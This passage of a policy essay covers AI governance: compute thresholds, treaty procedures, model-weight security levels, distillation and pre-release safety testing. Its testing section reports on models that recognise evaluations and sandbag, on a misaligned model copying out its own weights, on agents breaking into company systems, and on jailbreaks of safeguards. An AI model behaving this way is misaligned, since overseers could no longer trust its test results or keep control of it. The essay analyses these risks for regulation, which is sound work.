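Spending thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money pays for serving customers, which would not count as development under the FRONTIER Act. Even so, a leading company may soon spend enough in a few months to reach the bill's top tier, which is based on three years of spending.

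### Dangerous ability without a large training run

A training-compute threshold would miss some dangerous models even if lawmakers updated it every month, because a developer can produce a highly capable model without a large training run of its own.

Distillation is the clearest case. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A law that counts only the student's training run leaves out most of the computation behind its abilities. To address this, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links the clause to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, although the full cost of developing it seems to have been much higher. Lawmakers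 later dropped the clause. CSIS notes that it would have missed any small, powerful model made by another method.

Post-training causes a similar problem. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Frontier developers now use much more than that for post-training, which can replace some of the pre-training. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have focused more on the older model.

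The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If a company took an existing model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and added 2 × 10²⁴ of its own, the total would exceed the threshold of 10²⁶. But under this wording, someone who makes even small changes to an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ might count as a frontier developer after a few hours of work on rented chips. The bill also doesn't clearly cover distillation, because a model trained on another model's outputs is a new model, not a modification of the existing one.

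Developers and users can also use more computation when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training without these techniques may need only 10²⁴ with them. None of the compute thresholds now in law includes the computation used to answer.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes both the computation used to train a model and the computation used to produce an answer. That would describe a model's potential better, but it would be hard to put into law. The developer knows how much computation went into training, but the amount used per answer depends on the customer, and nobody can know the most that anyone will ever use. The testing rules could instead require developers to test their models with generous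 amounts of computation per answer, leaving the threshold unchanged.

The loophole may also be narrower than it looks. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that dangerous amounts of extra computation may be feasible only on large groups of chips. Inspectors would already be monitoring those groups under the kind of treaty he considers.

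### Is a crude measure good enough?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has written one of the main critiques of compute thresholds, thinks these problems rule out fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that it is "shortsighted" to write a fixed number into law, because nobody knows with any confidence how a model's compute relates to its dangers, and the relationship keeps changing. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

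Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, though they did not claim that compute measures risk well. They treat a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer review. The developer's obligations should then depend on the results of that review rather than on the amount of compute. The filter is easy to apply, works before training begins, and means the great majority of developers never have to deal with the regulator.

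The two positions are closer than they first appear. Hooker's criticism is a strong objection to a rule that treats models above the line as dangerous or models below it as safe. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that only requires developers to run some tests on models above the line, because if such a rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses some time and money.

But the defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody has to examine them. The EU's power to designate smaller models therefore matters, and a treaty that relied on compute alone would need a similar power. For the same reason, lawmakers should rely less on compute when imposing heavier duties, so a 10²⁶ threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must report a training run but a poor way to decide who is forbidden to carry one out.

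### Who may change the threshold?

Treaty proposals differ widely on how much computation a training run could use before it is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and ways to verify them, of which only four give figures. Those four would prohibit training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A ban at the lowest threshold would cover runs of a size that companies already carry out routinely, while one at the highest would affect almost nobody yet. Three of the four also set a second, lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a run would need a licence or monitoring.

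Whatever threshold states chose, they would soon need to revise it, and experience in Europe suggests that a quick legal procedure isn't enough to keep it current. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold on its own by a delegated act, a type of secondary law. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that in April the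 Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, which dated from 2023.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new official in the US Department of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The official could only raise the thresholds, and Congress would have to pass a new law to lower them. Yet the official would also have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The one-way rule protects companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its own powers, but it would undermine the bill's purpose if training becomes ten times more efficient every year.

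Under a treaty, the slowest way to change the rules would be a formal amendment that each state has to ratify. Some older treaties allow faster changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already on the treaty's list. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, a change recommended by the executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days.

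Even the faster procedures can take more than two years. Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok agents to its lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about twelve in 27 months. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would fall by a factor of nearly 180.

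States could avoid some of this delay by writing the change into the treaty from the start. The threshold might fall by an agreed factor every year unless a majority voted to stop it, so governments would need to act only to keep an outdated threshold. But nobody knows the right factor, and Ho's interval is wide enough that a schedule could easily be too slow or far too strict. A technical body could correct the schedule each year using test results, but states would have to trust it with a decision that affects their leading companies.

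They would also have to decide whether raising and lowering the threshold should be equally easy. Each time they lower it, more companies in more countries come under the treaty, and inspectors must track smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects this would eventually become impossible if training kept getting more efficient, for example once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The plan he analyses would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which is a much more intrusive rule than any threshold.

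## How could international rules keep model weights from being stolen?

The least restrictive requirement a treaty could place on developers of the models it covers is to protect the weights from theft. This would not delay training runs or give regulators a say over release. But it would be hard to meet, because the most capable thieves work for governments, including some that would have to sign the treaty.

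### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argued that thieves would want this file more than anything else an AI company owns, because it is the end product of all the chips, data and research used to make the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone with a copy of the weights needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

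A thief who has a model's weights escapes the controls that the developer has over paying customers, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Retraining takes little money or effort, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report on open-weight models for the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The loss is also permanent, because a court can order a thief to delete a copy but nobody can find out how many others exist. By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked and could not be recovered, and RAND thought that a second arguably had too.

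The huge size of the weights file gives defenders one advantage. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) in about four and a half hours over a gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware around the weights lets out only a megabit per second, copying the file would take about six months, which gives defenders time to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

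Know-how is much harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few employees hold a complete method. It makes sense for a treaty to start with the weights, because a rival who steals them doesn't have to pay for the training run, as one who steals only a method would. But a country that guarded only its weights could still lose its lead if rivals stole its methods.

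### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could gain access to weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
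|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, a second proof of identity at login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, joint approval of sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
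| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software only from highly trusted sources, eight independent layers |

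The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

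RAND did not write its security levels as a legal standard, and treaty drafters could not simply copy them. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a developer must withstand, so it stays meaningful as technology changes. However, no auditor can prove that a company would withstand an attack nobody has tried yet. Auditors can check whether a company has taken a list of specific security measures, but such a list goes out of date. A workable rule would probably need to set permanently which attackers developers must withstand and have a technical body keep the list of measures current.

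The most detailed attempt to write such a list for the highest level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the leading developers. The draft standard is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. The developer would do all its training and research on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "enclaves", each in a single building, which run only approved code and physically limit how much data can leave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

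The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It started with the measures that take longest, such as special buildings and chips with built-in protections. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Running a finished model securely is easier than doing research on one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center design for running models. Companies could build it today from proven technology if they accept fixed software and very limited connections. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change their code every day would find those conditions much harder to work under.

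### Where the leading developers stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to secure model weights among the standard parts of twelve companies' policies. But frontier companies' actual security seems to reach only about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment. That is not enough to protect model weights from states.

Anthropic describes its own security similarly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

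The companies' plans go somewhat further than their practice. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older comparison, found that Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI had not yet written its standard for more dangerous models. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for not holding itself to the recommendations its current policy makes for the whole industry, which include SL4.

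Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much extreme security would slow its key work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the matching physical security. Anthropic made more ordinary improvements sooner. In a company-wide effort that began in April, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

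Three incidents in 2026 tested these defences, though nobody reported a theft of weights in any of them. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not get its weights, and Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip.

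In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The same month, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to weights.

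None of this shows much about how well the companies guard the weights. Business systems usually have weaker protection than the systems that store weights, and a microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans and methods but not the weights. The lack of any reported theft is not very reassuring either. RAND notes that most advanced hacking operations last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

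A misaligned model could also copy its own weights out of the company, and Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. The break-ins of mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the company's internal systems, make this risk easier to take seriously. Many defences against spies also work against a model, but the draft standard contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

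### What the law already requires

AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their model weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not be enough. A company whose weights are stolen loses sales, but other people bear most of the harm if the thief uses the model in an attack. The company therefore has too little reason to pay for protection against the least likely and most dangerous attackers.

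Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A company that signs the Code of Practice, which explains what this involves, must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to SL3. The company must also consider other attackers as its models improve. The measures include a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encryption, background checks, confinement that keeps a model from copying itself out, and independent security reviews.

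California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. It sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply with a weak framework as long as it followed it. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections suited to the risk, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. That wording is vague, but it would have let a court find a company's security inadequate.

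A treaty would need a minimum of this kind, since one state gains little from another's promise that its companies will describe their security. It would also need someone to enforce it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four options for AI:

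- a legal standard for all high-risk developers, with inspections, test attacks by government hackers, and suspension for those who fail
- a security standard that applies only to companies selling to the federal government
- certification by an industry body
- voluntary cooperation between companies and government

They expect the first option to give the most security, including against states, and to cost the industry the most. It also suits a treaty best, because a government can't promise other governments that its companies will improve their security unless it can compel them to.

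### What makes an international rule difficult

International rules for protecting model weights could be based on the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which sorts material into three categories by type and quantity and requires stricter guarding for the more dangerous categories. Since an amendment took effect in 2016, the convention has covered material used and stored inside a country as well as material in international transport. Each state remains responsible for its own nuclear security, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends advisers to inspect the arrangements only if the state invites them.

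An AI treaty could match security levels to capability thresholds in a similar way. Anthropic already does this internally, moving a model to stronger protections when the model reaches a threshold or the company can't show that it is far enough below one. The treaty could require SL3 immediately for every frontier model and SL4 by an agreed date. Requiring SL5 immediately would in effect ban frontier models, because no developer could comply. But states would have to decide soon whether they want SL5 later, because the buildings and chips it needs take a long time to produce.

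The first difficulty is that a treaty protects models only as well as its least secure member does. Suppose companies in three countries have models of similar ability, two guarded at SL4 and one at SL2. A criminal group that wants the ability will steal the one at SL2, however well the other two are guarded. The treaty therefore needs every country with a frontier developer to join, though there are few such countries. It also needs to cover countries that only host data centres, because a company that rents computers abroad may send its weights there. Anthropic expects its own exposure to grow for this reason as it adds computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The duty to protect a model should therefore apply wherever a copy is stored, not only where the developer has its headquarters.

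States also have mixed motives, since a government may want to protect its own companies' weights but have access to its rivals'. The agencies best able to advise on defence are often the ones that spy, and if they explain how to block a method of attack, they may no longer be able to use it themselves. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations.

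States could promise not to steal weights, but such promises have a poor record. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal companies' secrets for commercial advantage, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also did not cover spying for national security. Frontier weights have both commercial and military value, so a government that stole them could always say it had done so for national security.

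A duty to guard weights doesn't depend on a promise not to spy, because each state gains from protecting its own models even if all the others go on spying. Under most arms control agreements, a state doesn't gain from complying if the others don't. The treaty would help most where states have the least reason of their own to guard weights, for example in a country that hosts foreign companies' data centres and would lose little from a theft.

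Strong secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check compliance. To a security officer, an inspector who can enter the building and examine the system is another insider, possibly one with ties to a foreign government. Under the draft SL5 standard, only people who have passed the strictest vetting could enter the protected areas without an escort. Written reports can also reveal too much. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights but blacks out caveats on six of them and doesn't identify the six, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. States could begin by checking each other's laws, audits and budgets, while each country's own authority inspected the details confidentially. This would be less intrusive than foreign inspection of the sites, but states would have to trust each other's inspectors.

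### Distillation: copying ability without taking the file

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which requires only an ordinary customer account. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report accusing laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

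Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. People also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

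A treaty could hardly ban a technique that developers use every day on their own models, but it could require them to make unauthorised copying harder, for instance by checking the identity of large customers or revealing less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic does the latter by showing customers a summary of the reasoning and having a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that the main model writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, it trained models on the kind of transcripts a copier would collect. With the defences on, the models improved clearly less at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them.

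Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement in a high-risk field. A popular service handles far more conversations than that, so a patient copier who spreads the work over many accounts could be hard to detect. Anthropic also expects that blocking distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive, so a state that tightened the rules on distillation without improving the security of weights might encourage theft.

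Distillation is not a full substitute for theft. The copier needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it, and may end up with only part of the original's ability. The copier also has to be able to question the original, so outsiders can't distil a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, though they can still steal it. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most when a company is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. A duty to guard weights is therefore most useful before a model is released and somewhat less useful once it is on sale.

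### Open-weight models

RAND observes that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. The EU's Code of Practice accordingly stops applying its security commitment to a model at that point. It also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. This second exemption is sensible if the only aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it means that one company's decision to publish can lower the security required of all the others.

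Open-weight models often lag only a short time behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tested open-weight models on simulated weapons and intelligence work. It found that they were behind the frontier, typically performing between Anthropic's Sonnet and Mythos-class models, but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

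A delay of several months can still be valuable if people use it well. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was a significant advance in hacking ability. It held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can repair critical software. If a thief had published the weights in the first week, attackers would have had the same tool before the repairs were done.

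Publishing weights also has benefits that a treaty could easily destroy. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and a country with no frontier developer can adapt a model to its own languages. Özcan and colleagues note that the software platform GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They also cite an estimate that all open-source software together will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but admit there is little direct evidence on the economic value of open-weight models.

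One proposal is tiered release, in which the evidence about a model's risks determines how open it becomes. A developer might first offer access through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if tests and experience suggest that the dangers are manageable. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest. Tiered release lets a developer stop at any point before the weights are published, but people who rely on open-weight models would have to wait. They would also have good reason to worry if the countries with the strongest closed models decided which dangers were manageable.

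Developers can instead try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed less than a sixth of the improvement between the two models, probably because much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material. A government deciding whether to allow publication would therefore need to know what the finished model can do, including after such retraining, not only what its developer left out.

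## What can a safety test before release show?

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. Proving that a model is safe to release is much harder. A developer might argue that its model can't cause a certain harm, that it could but won't, or that safeguards would stop any user who tried to make it do so. Each claim is generally harder to establish than the one before.

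### A hacking test, step by step

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Testers begin by choosing a danger and deciding what would count as evidence of it. For hacking, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's test is mainly relevant to the second ability.

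Testers then set the tasks. AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not intended.

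The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. AISI ran the models without the developer's safeguards, as is usual in hacking tests. It also gave them plenty of time, and half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours.

A score means little without a comparison, so testers often give the same tasks to older models or to people. AISI compared three models:

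| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people had spent five months building the network, Zero Energy. Some press coverage compared that building time with the model's five-hour attack, but a fair comparison would require skilled human hackers to attack the same network.

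Finally, the testers decide what the results mean. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Thesis9 lists several reasons AISI gave for caution. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break in from outside or avoid detection. But AISI also describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves the whole range may be capable of more.

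AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within days, despite rating it Critical. The company says it tightened safeguards on risky hacking requests and added extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. The case for release therefore depended on those safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its test.

### The model cannot do it

Even a model that fails every attempt at a task may have the ability. If it fails n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below

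1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 failures, this is 22%. If the true success rate were that high, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, ten attempts would come to about $1,700.

More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the testers were using the model badly. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computation or different instructions. Users have found such improvements in earlier models after their release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share solved by an OpenAI model that was already on sale rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A tester who didn't know to add those words would have missed most of the model's ability to solve these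 problems.

Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit security flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by a security firm, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but the model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The targets differed, and AISI had accidentally given the models a head start, so the two results are consistent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), and Zero Energy had no staff to evade. Still, a regulator who saw only one of these evaluations could have reached a very different view of the model.

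A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers keep changing their models, so they may need to repeat a test after further training. *The Last Ones*, an older AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. But the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

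A claim that a model can't do a task is most convincing when the model fails even easy versions of it after testers have given it a lot of help. This leaves a margin in case someone later discovers a trick that improves the model's performance. Tests of the leading models' hacking ability no longer show that margin.

### The model will not do it

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer may argue that the model is not disposed to use it against people's wishes. To check this, testers put the model in situations where it could deceive its users, sabotage their work or gain access nobody gave it. One success is enough to prove an ability, but here the testers need to rule out behaviour that may be very rare. If they see no misbehaviour in n sessions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in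 a million sessions, they would need about three million sessions with no misbehaviour.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for break-ins like those of 2026, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search found only the four cases Anthropic already knew about. The company's first, much smaller search had missed one of them.

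Even millions of test sessions without a problem would prove little if the model could tell tests from real use and behaved better in tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

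A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. That would weaken the evidence about its abilities as well. Anthropic's argument about misalignment therefore begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

Developers can back up testing by monitoring what a model does after release. However, the AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

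In its August report, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, after calling it very low in February. METR examined Anthropic's case in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

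The review was fairly light, as the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The reviewers' reasoning still matters for regulation. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that reason for confidence will disappear as models improve, and better evidence about their dispositions would have to replace it.

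### The safeguards would stop a user

Many dangerous uses begin with a person asking a model for help, so developers train models to refuse and add filters that block harmful requests and answers. To show that these safeguards work, a developer has to account for attackers who word their requests carefully, learn from each refusal and keep trying long after the test ends. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real figure could be higher because attackers improve with practice, or lower because the developer can notice them and close their accounts.

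AISI's test results support this. According to the UK government, the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A few hours' work would deter a casual troublemaker but is unlikely to deter a criminal group, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with others.

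Safeguards can also fail because a company has not turned them on everywhere its models are used. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with its models. A test of the filters before release would not have revealed this, because the fault was in where the company had installed them.

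Users can remove all the safeguards from an open-weight model. According to Özcan and colleagues, even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to rely mainly on showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after retraining.

The order of difficulty can vary. Testers can at least attack a filter to see whether it holds, but a model good enough at deception might hide its dispositions from every test they know. The claim that such a model won't cause harm could be the hardest to establish.

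### Safety cases

Regulators could set a pass mark, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, or they could require a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The developer divides the argument into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and reviewers look for the weakest claim. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Oil platforms differ too much for one checklist to cover every danger, and the same is true of AI models and the companies that run them.

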